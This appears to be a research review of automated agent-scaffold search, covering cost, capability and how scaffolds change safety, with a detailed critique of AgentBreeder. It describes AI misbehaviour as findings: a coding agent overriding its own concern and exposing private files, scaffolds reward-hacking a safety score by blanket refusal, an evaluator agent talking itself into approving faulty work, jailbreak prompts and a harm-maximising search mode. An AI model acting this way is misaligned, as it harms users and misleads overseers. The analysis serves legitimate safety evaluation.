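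To find when a search pays for itself, let D be its one-time cost. The hand-made scaffold costs c per question and answers a share a of questions correctly. The new scaffold costs c′ and answers a share a′ correctly. After n questions, the new scaffold has cost D + nc′ in total and produced na′ correct answers. Its cost per correct answer falls below that of the hand-made scaffold, c/a, once:

n > D / (c × a′/a − c′)

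Suppose the search costs $300, and the hand-made scaffold answers 60% of questions correctly at 10 cents per question. The new scaffold answers 72% correctly at 11 cents per question. Getting the same number of correct answers from the hand-made scaffold would cost 12 cents for each question the new one handles, so the new scaffold saves 1 cent per question and the search pays for itself after 30,000 questions. If the new scaffold instead costs 13 cents per question, the search never pays for itself, because the running cost has risen by 30% and the number of correct answers by only 20%.

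In El and colleagues' experiments, the search needed about 15,000 questions to break even on reading comprehension and on mixed subjects, and only the version that ignored earlier designs could do so. No version would ever have paid for itself on math or graduate-level science. The science scaffolds were barely more accurate than the hand-made ones, if at all. The math result is more surprising, because accuracy rose by more than a third in the two better versions. Going by the formula, the cost per question must have risen by at least as much.

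Cost per correct answer is a sensible measure for someone who answers thousands of similar questions and can easily tell which answers are right. It is less useful when a single success is worth a great deal. Davidson and colleagues note that the running cost for a single user is tiny compared with the cost of training, so a scaffold that multiplies the running cost by 80 may still be worth paying for if someone needs to do a difficult task only once. A scaffold that is too expensive for a customer service department can therefore be very cheap for an attacker, which matters when deciding who should have access to it.

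Breaking even after 15,000 questions also requires the scaffold to stay useful for that long. A company that handles 1,000 questions a day would reach that number in about two weeks, but a team that handles 20 a day would need two years, and by then better models would have replaced the one the scaffold was designed for.

### Signs of a shrinking advantage

The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute uses SWE-bench, a benchmark of bug fixing, to compare the strongest model in a simple ReAct loop with the strongest agent anyone had built at the time. The difference was largest in late 2024, when the best scaffold raised the average success rate by almost 40%. This seems to be a relative increase, which would turn a success rate of 40% into nearly 56%. For much of the period, a new model in the simple loop didn't match the best agent built on the previous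 generation of models.

In the UK AI Security Institute's most recent tests, which cover models released up to October 2025, the two lines had begun to converge. Rosser and Foerster's search also produced smaller gains with newer models. The institute treats the cause of the convergence as uncertain. Scaffolds may be losing their value, but the benchmark may also be running out of unsolved tasks, which leaves scaffolds less room to help. Developers also need time to build scaffolds for a new model, so the best scaffolds for the newest models may not have existed yet.

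Ben Sghaier and colleagues kept the model fixed and tested one scaffold as its developers changed it. They ran 35 successive releases of Qwen Code, a coding agent from Alibaba, with the same copy of a Qwen model. Each release attempted 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified twice, with a limit of ten minutes per attempt.

The releases solved 30.5% of the tasks on average, with scores between 23% and 39%. Later releases did slightly better overall, but the trend was weak enough to be due to chance (p = 0.231), and one of the earliest releases had the highest score. The average number of tokens per task rose by over 70%, from about 391,000 in the first nine releases to nearly 668,000 in the latest ones. The opening prompt grew by about 8%, and the agent took 18% more turns. These two effects compound because the scaffold resends the whole conversation at every turn.

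Some of the variation between releases is noise. The two attempts at a task had the same outcome 87.7% of the time, and at that rate 35 equally good releases would still have produced scores spread over roughly ten points. The actual spread was 16 points, so some releases probably were better than others, but the study can't identify them with confidence. It also covers only one scaffold and one model, and the time limit may have lowered the scores of later releases, which took more turns.

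This is stronger evidence about ordinary software development than about scaffold search. Many of the changes, such as support for more interface languages, had nothing to do with fixing bugs. Qwen Code also began as a copy of Google's Gemini CLI, so its developers had a reasonable scaffold from the start. Their more than 300 automated tests checked whether the program worked, but not how many tasks the agent solved or how many tokens it used. In one release, token use rose by 52% with no change in the success rate, and every test passed. A search that scored each version on both measures would have detected the increase.

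### What training absorbs

Scaffolds could also lose their value if models learn to do what the scaffolds do, as Brown argued about reasoning models. Brilliantov and colleagues tested a version of this argument for machine-learning work.

Older systems for this work request code from the model, run it themselves and choose what to try next. Brilliantov and colleagues rebuilt the usual parts in one program and added them one at a time, with the same model, hardware and time limit. Giving the model direct access to files and a command line produced the largest improvement, and none of the parts added after that helped significantly. They also compared four rules for choosing which earlier solution to revise, and the best and worst differed by 2.71 percentile points on the human leaderboards, with an interval from −1.44 to 6.60.

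Adding more agents didn't help either. On 14 competitions, a single long session with a few simple tools earned a medal 55.7% of the time. Encouraging the agent to delegate work to helpers gave 45.2%, and running three copies side by side gave 52.4%. When the three copies could also message one another, the rate fell to 33.3%, a drop too large to be luck.

Brilliantov and colleagues then compared this plain agent, which they call Malena, with four elaborate published systems. With the model GLM 5.2, Malena won medals in 62.5% of competitions, while the best of the four won them in 47.1%. None of the four significantly beat Malena with any leading model. With the smaller Gemma 4 31B, one of the four did better than Malena on average, though the intervals overlap. This fits the argument, since a weaker model has absorbed less of what scaffolding provides.

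The comparison has weaknesses, some of which Brilliantov and colleagues acknowledge. Many of the intervals are wide, and the researchers may have tuned their own agent better than its rivals, although they fixed faults in the other systems. People designed all of these systems, so an automated search might still find a better one. The plain agent wasn't always cheaper to run. With GLM 5.2, it used about $12 of tokens per run because a single long session keeps resending its history, while one of the elaborate systems used about $2. Hardware cost more than tokens for both systems.

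The developer also pays for training only once, while users pay for scaffolding with every question. *Thomson* (2026) describes further training of a large Qwen model that provided most of the benefit of combining four samples per question. Combining samples had raised the original model's average score by 6.1 points, to 71.2. The trained model scored 71.9 with a single sample, at about a quarter of the running cost, and combining four samples then added only 2.0 points.

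However, a model can't absorb every scaffold. Gai, Block and Risteski (2026), in *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations*, tried to train a small model to do without a scaffold what it could do with one. The scaffold called Qwen3-1.7B 85 times per competition math problem, first to make separate attempts and then to combine them in stages. It solved 43.6% of the problems, compared with about 31% for a single call. After training on transcripts of the scaffold's successful runs, the same model solved only about 36% in one pass. Using more training data or changing more of the weights made little difference, but a model with more than twice as many parameters closed the gap.

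Gai and colleagues also proved that such a gap is sometimes unavoidable. Their example is deciding whether a route exists between two points in a network. The scaffold queries the model only about whether one point links directly to another, which is easy, and records the points it has reached. For a network of N points, it needs at most N² queries. The proof covers models with a fixed number of layers whose chain of reasoning can grow only with the logarithm of the problem's size. No amount of training would let such a model solve every case by itself, unless a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is false.

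The proof doesn't apply to models that reason at length. In an arithmetic experiment with 20 steps per problem, accuracy jumped to match the scaffold's once the model had learned to write out 19 of the steps. Over the past few years, developers have made models larger and had them reason for longer. The work of Gai and colleagues therefore helps explain why a new generation of models can learn to do what a scaffold does, even when further training doesn't teach the old generation to do it.

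Absorption doesn't always mean the work on a scaffold was wasted. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* points out that the records of a good harness can serve as training data. The harness's benefit may then survive in the weights of a later model, though only someone who can train that model can arrange this.

### Harder tasks for new scaffolds

The main reply to the absorption argument is that better models make new tasks possible, and these tasks need their own scaffolds. In March 2026, an engineer at Anthropic described building a harness that writes whole applications from a one-sentence request. A planner turns the request into a detailed specification, a generator writes the code, and an evaluator clicks through the running program and reports faults. The evaluator is separate because agents tend to rate their own work too highly. It still needed several rounds of tuning,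 because at first it would find a real fault and then produce reasons to approve the work anyway.

The engineer asked for a program for making retro video games. Claude Opus 4.5 alone produced one that looked reasonable, but the games didn't respond to the controls. Within the harness, the same model produced a program that made playable games, at more than 20 times the cost.

Newer models made parts of the harness unnecessary. An earlier version, for Claude Sonnet 4.5, regularly cleared the model's context and handed its notes to a fresh agent, because Sonnet tended to finish early when it seemed to be running out of space. Opus 4.5 mostly didn't finish early, so the engineer dropped the resets. The harness had also divided the work into stages of one feature each. The engineer removed these stages too, because Opus 4.6 could work coherently for more than two hours without them.

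The engineer kept the planner because without it the model started building at once and produced fewer features. The evaluator wasted money on tasks that Opus 4.6 could do reliably alone, but it still helped with harder ones. One of these was a browser-based music studio that took about four hours and $124 to build. The evaluator found that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline and that the record button didn't record anything. The engineer concluded that the range of useful harnesses changes as models improve but doesn't get smaller.

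This evidence is thin. It consists of a few runs judged by the person who built the harness, who works at the company that sells the model. The single agent also had less than a twentieth of the harness's budget, and several separate attempts with a simple test of the controls might have produced a working game. But the account is specific about which parts became useless and when, and other work supports it. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, the parts that make up for a model's weaknesses tend to become unnecessary, and the mathematics agent Pharos did without several parts of another system, Danus. Some harness is still needed when a task is too long for the model's context.

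If the engineer is right, scaffolds should help less on any fixed benchmark as models become able to solve its tasks alone, but should help again on harder tasks. The convergence on SWE-bench is therefore consistent with both sides of the argument. A better test would compare simple and elaborate scaffolds, at equal cost, on new tasks that each generation of models can barely solve.

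## What it would mean for risk to grow faster than capability

A scaffold that helps an agent finish long programming jobs will probably help it finish long cyberattacks too. The disputed claim is that risk grows faster than capability. Whether that is true of a given scaffold can depend on how one defines and measures risk.

### Three kinds of risk

An agent can become more skilled at harmful tasks. For example, someone who wants to steal a company's data will get further with an agent that keeps track of its work. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that such an agent may be doing exactly what its user intends, because the harmful goal comes from the user.

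A scaffold can also make an agent less likely to refuse. *V3AST-Bench* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), a safety benchmark for coding agents, describes how this can happen. The standing instructions in OpenAI's Codex tell the model to keep going until it has completely resolved the request. In one test, the model Kimi K3 received a request to let anyone download a company's support files without logging in. It noted that this would expose private data and considered pausing. It then reasoned that its instructions to work autonomously ruled out stopping to ask, and published the change. In another run of the same test, it decided that the instructions didn't override safety, and it stopped.

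Finally, an agent can do harm that nobody asked for. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models in five scaffolds 100 everyday tasks, such as booking a clinic appointment without revealing a private calendar entry. The agents failed at least one safety requirement in 15.7% of 53,100 runs. Even among runs that met every requirement for correct work, 9.9% failed a safety requirement. On a task about freight bills, 40% of runs recommended a duplicate or incorrect payment.

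Some of these failures aren't harmful acts. For example, one requirement was to keep a child's school pickup covered, and an answer that didn't mention the pickup failed it. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) divides harm without human malice into mistakes and scheming, in which an AI agent covertly pursues its own aims. ShellBench's scores don't distinguish mistakes from scheming.

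The instruction in the bug report to publish passwords fits best under weaker refusal, because the agent complies with an attacker's harmful request, even though the user doesn't want the harm.

### A formula for expected harm

For harm that someone requests, the expected total is a product of four terms:

expected harm = N × c × s × h

N is the number of attempts, c is the chance that the agent complies, s is the chance that it succeeds if it complies, and h is the average harm per success. These terms differ between kinds of request, so a careful estimate requires multiplying them separately for each kind and adding the results. Otherwise, an agent that helps with petty fraud but refuses serious crimes would look more dangerous than it is.

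*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) similarly multiplies attack volume, success rate and harm per success. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) multiplies how often a chain of events starts, how likely it is to finish, and how much harm results. Neither formula has a separate term for compliance, but both can count a refusal as a failed attempt. This gives the right total but hides whether risk rose because the agent became more skilled or more willing.

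Suppose a new scaffold raises an agent's success rate from 30% to 45% on both benign and harmful tasks, while the number of harmful requests and the harm per success stay the same.

| | Compliance | Success | Harmful successes per 1,000 requests | Change in harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old scaffold | 10% | 30% | 30 | – |
| New scaffold, same compliance | 10% | 45% | 45 | 1.5 times |
| New scaffold, compliance doubled | 20% | 45% | 90 | 3 times |
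| New scaffold, compliance cut | 4% | 45% | 18 | 0.6 times |

Success on benign tasks grows by a factor of 1.5 in every case. With compliance fixed, harm grows by the same factor. If the new scaffold also doubles compliance, harm grows by a factor of 3, twice the factor for capability. If the scaffold cuts compliance to 4%, harm falls by 40%, even though the agent has become better at harmful tasks.

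Even if risk grows no faster than capability, the result may be unacceptable. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (2023) suggests weighing the number of misuses and their average harm against the number of uses and their average benefit. If an agent already does more harm than good, multiplying both by 1.5 makes the net harm 1.5 times as large.

The other two terms can change as well. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) separates increases in an attack's chance of success from increases in the number of attacks and the value of reachable targets. A scaffold that halves the cost of a run could lead to more attempts without making any of them more likely to succeed.

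### Telling unwillingness from inability

Feng and colleagues found a case in which harm differed between two scaffolds while capability didn't. They paired each of their 212 risky tasks with a "capability twin", the same work with the danger removed. They scored an agent's safety only on tasks whose twin it had completed in all four runs, and counted a task as harmful if the agent caused harm in any of four runs of the risky version. The model GLM-5.3 completed 96.2% of the twins in both Codex and a simpler scaffold, Mini-SWE-agent, but it caused harm on 28.4% of the scored tasks in Mini-SWE-agent and on 77.0% in Codex, 2.7 times the rate.

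GLM-5.3 is an extreme case. Feng and colleagues tried eight other models in both scaffolds, and each model's harm rate differed between the two by about five points or less. They also ran Codex with its approval requests and built-in sandbox switched off, so the 77% doesn't apply to Codex with those safeguards on.

Without benign twins for comparison, an agent that can't do a harmful task may appear to be refusing it. Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *How Brittle is Agent Safety?*, found that some models seemed to refuse more often on the longest harmful tasks than on the shortest. They attribute this to agents failing tasks that were too hard for them, which looked like refusal. In *SEAM* (2026), a test of agents that operate a computer, GPT-6.1 Sol at high effort had a harm rate near zero. But it ran out of steps on 94.7% of the harmful tasks and 74.7% of their benign twins, mostly because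 it kept revisiting the same pages, so *SEAM* doesn't treat the low rate as proof of greater safety. If a scaffold search fixed that loop, measured harm might jump even though the model was no more willing to cause harm.

Researchers can measure compliance and success separately. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) reports how often an agent refuses and how much harm it does when it doesn't. Severity usually gets less attention. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) notes that many tests record only whether the agent completed a harmful task or refused it. Such a test would give an agent the same score whether it left private data in a draft, which the user can delete, or sent the data to a stranger.

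### Harm that nobody requested

The compliance term doesn't apply when nobody has asked for the harm. N is then the number of ordinary tasks, and the agent has some chance of a harmful action at each step. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) writes the chance of at least one such action in T steps as 1 − (1 − q)^T, where q is the chance per step. If q is 0.1%, a 50-step task has a 4.9% chance of a harmful action and a 100-step task has a 9.5% chance. Doubling the length therefore slightly less than doubles the risk. (The paper wrongly states that it more than doubles.)

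A scaffold that lets an agent work for longer adds this kind of risk even if each step is as safe as before. It may add as much usefulness. In *Odysseys* (2026), a benchmark of long web tasks, raising the limit from 100 steps to 200 increased Claude Opus 4.6's rate of perfect completion from 44.5% to 76.5%, a factor of 1.7. If the rate of unrequested harm per step stayed constant, the chance of such harm in a run would have at most doubled, and it probably rose by much less, since only 14.5% of runs reached the new limit.

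### How the choice of tasks changes the ratio

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) analyzes a simple model of long tasks. If an agent gets each step right with probability p, and a single mistake ruins the task, it completes a task of n steps with probability p^n. A better scaffold that raised p from 0.95 to 0.98 would raise the probability of completing the task from 0.95^n to 0.98^n.

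| Length of task | Success at p = 0.95 | Success at p = 0.98 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 steps | 77.4% | 90.4% | 1.2 times |
| 50 steps | 7.7% | 36.4% | 4.7 times |

For an n-step task, the growth factor is (0.98/0.95)^n, which depends on the task's length and not its purpose. A researcher who measured capability on 5-step benign tasks and risk on 50-step harmful ones would find that risk grew by a factor about four times as large as capability's. Swapping the lengths would reverse the result, even though the scaffold improves each step equally in both experiments.

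Real agents don't fit this model exactly, because they can notice and correct mistakes. Sinha and colleagues also found that a model's accuracy per step fell as its earlier errors built up in its context, although models that reason before answering largely avoided this. The figure of 4.7 is therefore only an illustration, but small improvements in reliability tend to matter more on longer tasks. Many serious crimes, such as breaking into a company's network, take many steps, so a benchmark of short tasks could badly understate how much a scaffold adds to the danger. It would also understate how much the scaffold helps with long legitimate projects.

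The choice of unit can also reverse a comparison. If success rises from 60% to 75% on benign tasks and from 4% to 8% on harmful ones, capability has grown more in percentage points (15 against 4), but risk has grown more in relative terms (a factor of 2 against 1.25). The relative figure is the useful one for total harm, because the formula multiplies its terms. Measuring harm also requires choosing whether to count dollars, deaths or something else. Anterola and colleagues found that AI companies' limits for cyber risk don't share a unit. Google DeepMind's limit refers to additional expected harm and OpenAI's to what the model can do, so a model could cross one without crossing the other.

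The risk a scaffold adds depends on the threat, because the same scaffold may help a beginner a lot and an expert very little. Murray and colleagues therefore estimate risk separately for each scenario, defined by who attacks, what they attack and how. A ratio of capability to risk is meaningful only if the tasks, unit and threat are stated.

### Exposing a weakness or creating one

When harm rises under a new scaffold, the cause may be a latent weakness that was already in the model or a new weakness that the scaffold created. The difference affects who can fix it. Three tests help tell the two apart.

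If a model agrees to a harmful request without a scaffold, the scaffold didn't create its willingness. A refusal is less informative, because the model may behave differently once it has tools. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, had very different refusal rates for single questions and longer agent tasks.

If a failure comes from a flaw in the model's weights, it should recur across many unrelated scaffolds. Koc and colleagues found that the choice of model accounted for 75.5% of the variation in safety failures and the scaffold for only 4.7%, which suggests that most of those failures come from the models. In tests with attackers, however, the scaffold made a large difference. *HarnessRisk* (2026) found that attacks on the same model could succeed more than four times as often in one scaffold as in another.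 In *HarnessSafe* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol scored 39.4 for containing persistent threats in Claude Code and 62.3 in Codex.

**Would retraining the model remove it?** Researchers can rarely run this experiment, but comparing successive models in the same scaffold is a rough substitute. In Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8 both completed 92.0% of Feng and colleagues' capability twins, but Opus 4.6 caused harm on 52.8% of the scored tasks and Opus 4.8 on 20.9%. Training evidently removed much of that weakness, though the two models may differ in other ways.

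The tests are harder to apply when harm comes only from a combination of model calls. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies scaffolds that update their own prompts, memory, skills and tools. In its example, a rule lets an authorized group use certain bank accounts. One update adds Bob to the group, and another adds an account to those the group can use. Each update is safe alone, but together they give Bob access to an account he shouldn't be able to use.

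To find such cases, Zhang and colleagues ran each task with neither update, with each one alone and with both. They counted a pair as a failure only if the run with both updates was unsafe and the other three runs were safe. They found 43 unsafe pairs and 18 unsafe sets of three in which every smaller combination was safe. No attacker designed any of the updates. The failure rate varied widely across the three benchmarks (19 of 1,243 eligible pairs, 22 of 157 and 2 of 11), and all the tests used one fairly small model, Qwen3-32B.

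*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) proves with a minimal example that combining safe parts does not guarantee a safe whole. One agent has ability A, another has ability B, and a forbidden result requires both, so the agents can reach it together but not alone. Spera acknowledges that the mathematics is simple.

Bob's case looks like a weakness that the scaffold created. The bare model doesn't show it, since without the scaffold there is no group and no list of accounts. It also doesn't recur, because it disappears when either update is missing. The retraining test is less clear. If both updates appear in the same prompt, a better-trained model might question the access. But if a scaffold divides the work among separate calls, each containing only a harmless part, the model has no evidence of harm, and retraining it to refuse would mean refusing harmless work too. Checking the combination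 is a more natural remedy. Zhang and colleagues added such a check to the scaffold without changing the model, and it cut failures on one benchmark from 22 to two.

In some cases, the model and the scaffold both contribute to the risk. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025) gives the example of making an illegal drug through individually innocuous steps. A model might refuse the whole request but help with each step. In that case, the model already had the skill (s in the formula), and the scaffold raised c by creating a way around the refusal.

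### Before and after release

Exposing a latent weakness can help or harm, depending on when it happens. Before release, only testers are making attempts, so N is zero for real attacks, and the developer can still retrain the model, change the scaffold or hold the product back. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) describes a developer that doesn't release an assistant if its estimated risk is above a set threshold. A search that looks for unsafe scaffolds, as one version of Rosser and Foerster's does, could improve that estimate.

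After release, the same discovery may give attackers a working method while many people have access to the model. The developer that Clymer and colleagues describe keeps testing, and repairs safeguards or restricts access before the risk passes the threshold. That works for a model on the developer's servers, but nobody can recall weights that the public has downloaded.

Testing before release can't find everything. Zhang and colleagues note that an unsafe combination can stay hidden until a later task uses both updates. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, argue that attackers can improve an agent with few resources, so an assessment made at release can go out of date. A private report of a problem found late is still useful if the developer can fix it. Finding the problem early prevents nothing if the developer releases the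 model unchanged.

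## A search scored for capability and safety together

A developer who wants to find unsafe scaffolds before release can include safety in the score that guides a search. Rosser and Foerster did this in AgentBreeder (NeurIPS 2025). It can search for scaffolds that are both capable and safe, or it can reward harm to find out how dangerous a scaffold can become while remaining useful. They report a large gain in safety and conclude that unsafe scaffolds are easier to find than safe ones. Their published scores only partly support the first claim and give very little support to the second.

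### How AgentBreeder works

AgentBreeder builds on Hu and colleagues' search and starts from the same seven hand-made scaffolds. The simplest is chain of thought, in which the model reasons step by step. Self-consistency takes a vote among several chains of thought. Two others are debate and self-refinement, in which the model criticizes and revises its own answer. Step-back abstraction asks for the general principles before the answer, quality-diversity collects different answers and combines them, and role assignment chooses an expert role for the model to play. The backbone model is GPT-4o mini and the meta agent is Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from 2024 and long out of date.

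In each generation, the meta agent writes ten new scaffolds. It either changes one existing scaffold (mutation) or combines two (crossover), with mutation weighted twice as heavily. For a mutation, it receives a randomly chosen instruction, such as turning one of the agents into a skeptic or adding an agent that oversees ethics.

One of the resulting scaffolds consults experts in physics, biology and chemistry. A devil's advocate challenges each expert, the expert answers, and two more agents combine the answers and check the format. This takes 11 model calls per question, compared with one for chain of thought, so part of any gain may come from extra computation, as with Hu and colleagues' search.

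Each search uses one capability benchmark: DROP for reading comprehension, MMLU for mixed school and college subjects, or GPQA for graduate-level science. The validation set is split evenly between questions a chain-of-thought agent had answered correctly and questions it had got wrong, which makes small differences between scaffolds easier to see. For safety, each scaffold answers 100 harmful prompts from the SaladData collection, including jailbreaks, which are worded to get past a model's refusals. Another model judges each answer using yes-or-no questions that Rosser and Foerster adapted from the principles Anthropic had published for its models.

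The search then chooses parents for the next generation from the Pareto front, which consists of the scaffolds that no other scaffold matches or beats on both measures. Among the seeds, for example, quality-diversity scored 78.0 on reading and 25.8 on safety, while step-back abstraction scored 71.4 and 40.8. Each is better on one measure, so both are on the front. Debate scored 69.9 and 36.4, which is worse than step-back abstraction on both, so it is not on the front.

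A single weighted score would be simpler, but someone would have to decide in advance how many points of capability a point of safety is worth. Jiang, Cai and colleagues (2026), whose later search *MOAE* has safety as one of three objectives, point out that a poor choice of weights can discard candidates that some users would have wanted.

To keep the designs varied, AgentBreeder also groups scaffolds by the similarity of their names and code, and finds a separate Pareto front in each group, so debate could still become a parent if it were in a different group from step-back. It isn't clear how much this helps. *Harmony Harness* (Yu, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) tried several other measures of how much two scaffolds' code differs, and found that they barely tracked differences in behavior.

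AgentBreeder has three modes. The safety mode, which Rosser and Foerster call "blue", maximizes capability and safety. The harm mode ("red") maximizes capability and harm, and the capability mode ignores safety. They ran the safety and capability modes for 20 generations on each of the three benchmarks. The safety runs cost about $600 in total, and the capability runs about $400. They ran the harm mode for ten generations on reading comprehension only, for about $115.

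### Gains in the safety mode

On held-out questions, the seeds scored between 18.0 and 40.8 for safety. Rosser and Foerster also tested helpfulness using TruthfulQA, a set of ordinary questions about subjects such as health and law. The seeds scored between 85.2 and 87.2 on it. The best seeds scored 78.0 on reading, 81.6 on mixed subjects and 32.4 on science. These are the scaffolds that the safety mode found.

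| | Capability | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, most capable | 79.0 | 46.4 | 88.0 |
| Reading, safest and best overall | 62.0 | 86.0 | 83.6 |
| Mixed subjects, most capable | 85.2 | 54.0 | 81.2 |
| Mixed subjects, safest and best overall | 84.0 | 84.4 | 76.0 |
| Science, most capable | 39.2 | 52.0 | 57.6 |
| Science, safest | 31.2 | 95.2 | 49.6 |
| Science, best overall | 36.8 | 49.2 | 86.8 |

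Rosser and Foerster report an average safety uplift of 79.4%, which Gringras cites as a sign that scaffold design matters for safety. The figure compares the best overall scaffold from each run with the safest seed's score of 40.8. The relative gains in the three runs were about 111%, 107% and 21%, or 45, 44 and 8 percentage points. The two large gains are far outside the margins of error, but the 8-point gain in the science run is not.

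Rosser and Foerster also report that the search maintained or improved capability, which is true of some scaffolds but often not of those with large safety gains. In the reading run, the scaffold that scored 86.0 for safety scored 16 points below the best seed on reading, and the scaffold that kept its reading score reached only 46.4 for safety. In the science run, the reported 21% improvement in capability came from a scaffold whose helpfulness had fallen to 57.6. Only the mixed-subjects run produced a scaffold with much better safety and no loss of capability, and that scaffold scored about ten points below the seeds on helpfulness.

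The scaffold with the highest safety score, 95.2, is a case of reward hacking. It answered science questions about as well as the seeds, but its helpfulness score was only 49.6. Rosser and Foerster noticed that some scaffolds replied "I'm sorry, I can't help with that" to any question outside their own domain. A scaffold that answers multiple-choice science questions and refuses everything else scores well on both measures that guide the search, although it is useless for most purposes. One of the mutation instructions made such designs easy to find by suggesting that the system return a default output whenever it detects harmful patterns.

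Rosser and Foerster rightly checked helpfulness, and they left the 95.2 out of their average. But the search never scored helpfulness, so it didn't penalize refusals. TruthfulQA is also fairly easy to pass. A scaffold that refused only harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as which household chemicals not to mix, could still score high on it.

### Whether unsafe scaffolds are easier to find

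In the harm mode, harmful answers raise a scaffold's score and the search keeps whatever scores well, so unsafe scaffolds emerge even though the meta agent receives no instruction to write them. Rosser and Foerster point out that this mode beat every seed on harm with half as many generations as the safety mode. They conclude that unsafe scaffolds are easier to find, and that scaffolding may be more likely to weaken a model's defenses than to strengthen them.

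The harm score uses the same SaladData questions with the scoring reversed, so a scaffold's harm and safety scores should add up to about 100. The table compares the seeds' harm scores with their safety scores from the other experiment.

| | Reading | Harm | Safety, other experiment | Harm plus safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 68.2 | 76.8 | 29.2 | 106.0 |
| Self-consistency | 69.6 | 70.8 | 22.8 | 93.6 |
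| Self-refinement | 62.6 | 71.6 | 26.0 | 97.6 |
| Debate | 63.2 | 56.0 | 36.4 | 92.4 |
| Step-back abstraction | 67.5 | 58.0 | 40.8 | 98.8 |
| Quality-diversity | 74.9 | 73.6 | 25.8 | 99.4 |
| Role assignment | 73.1 | 46.4 | 18.0 | 64.4 |
| Most harmful scaffold found | 67.7 | 81.6 | – | – |
| Most capable scaffold found | 75.0 | 26.0 | – | – |

The most harmful scaffold among the search's 100 new designs scored 81.6, less than five points above chain of thought, the simplest seed. Each score has a margin of 4.8 points either way, so the two intervals overlap. The two scaffolds also had about the same reading score, which makes them hard to distinguish.

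The most capable scaffold in the same run scored only 26.0 on harm, far below any seed, even though the search rewarded harm. It scored almost the same on reading as the quality-diversity seed, but their harm scores differed by 48 points, so a developer who looked only at reading scores could have picked either one. This supports Rosser and Foerster's broader warning that a scaffold's capability score doesn't indicate how safe it is.

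Rosser and Foerster also measured each search's overall progress by its hypervolume. Each scaffold is a point on a graph with capability on one axis and harm on the other, both running from 0 to 1, and covers the rectangle between that point and zero. With two objectives, the hypervolume is the total area that the front's rectangles cover. Among the seeds, quality-diversity covers 0.749 × 0.736, or 0.551. Chain of thought is more harmful but less capable, and adds a strip of 0.682 × (0.768 − 0.736), or 0.022, for a total of 0.573, which matches the published figure.

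The harm search raised the hypervolume to 0.603, a gain of about 5%. The safety mode's published gains are 12% to 13%, which would suggest that safe scaffolds were easier to find, though that mode had twice as many generations. But the safety mode's published hypervolumes don't match its test scores. The figure for the reading run is 0.439, although the safest scaffold in that run covers 0.62 × 0.86, or 0.533, by itself. When recalculated from the test scores, the hypervolume roughly doubles, from 0.308 for the seeds to 0.612 for the scaffolds the search found.

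Even the recalculated figures don't compare the safety and harm modes fairly. The seeds were already so harmful that a scaffold matching the best seed's capability and giving harmful answers every time would have raised the hypervolume by only 31%. The safety mode had much more room to improve, and its meta agent had instructions for making scaffolds safer, while the harm mode had none for making them more harmful. The experiment therefore can't show whether safer or more harmful scaffolds are easier to find. It does show that a user of GPT-4o mini hardly needed a search to get harmful answers, since chain of thought produced them for about three-quarters of the disguised requests.

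The seeds also don't clearly support the idea that scaffolding usually weakens a model. Chain of thought is the closest of the seven to the bare model, and the other six all scored lower on harm than it did in the harm experiment. In the safety experiment, two of the six were safer than chain of thought and four were less safe.

The results for role assignment also seem to conflict, since its safety score of 18.0 makes it the least safe seed while its harm score of 46.4 makes it the least harmful. The two scores add up to only 64, although each has a margin of about six points. This may be because both tests gave zero to answers that the judge couldn't read, but a change in the scaffold or the judge between experiments could have had the same effect. If unreadable answers did count as harmless, the most capable scaffold's harm score of 26.0 could also be misleading.

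### When the score ignores safety

Rosser and Foerster present the harm mode as a model of someone who unknowingly exposes weaknesses while trying to improve performance. But the harm mode rewards harmful answers, which that person wouldn't do. The capability mode is a closer match, since most developers who run a scaffold search don't score safety.

When the search ignored safety, safety did not get worse. The three seeds in the published comparison scored 17.8, 31.2 and 55.6 for safety, and the most capable scaffolds from the three runs scored 39.4, 58.0 and 43.8. Rosser and Foerster call the effect insignificant. They also tested three scaffolds from Hu and colleagues' earlier search, which had ignored safety too, and these scored 57.0, 61.0 and 76.4. Elaborate scaffolds may do well on this test because they restate the question or pass it between agents, which could break up the wording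 that a jailbreak depends on. They may also refuse more often, and this experiment has no helpfulness scores to rule that out.

These scores also make the 79.4% uplift look less certain. One seed here scored 55.6, well above the 40.8 of the safest seed in the safety experiment, and their intervals don't overlap. Against a baseline of 55.6, the same three scaffolds would have an average uplift of about 32%, and the one from the science run would be less safe than the seed.

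Yu and colleagues ran a similar comparison with a much newer model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, on coding tasks where the code had to pass its tests and withstand a known exploit. A search that scored only whether the code worked raised the share of secure solutions from 56.7% to 60.0% on the 30 tasks used for the search, a difference of one task. On unfamiliar kinds of vulnerability, the same kind of search left security about three points below the starting scaffold on one benchmark and seven points below on another, or roughly one task and two tasks. A search that scored both function and security raised security on those unfamiliar tasks by 20.0 and 10.7 points.

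Neither study shows that searching for capability alone reduces safety much, although the coding study's results suggest a small loss. Yu and colleagues found that better scaffolds often improved function and security together. But their measure concerns mistakes in code, so it can't show whether an agent has become more willing to help an attacker.

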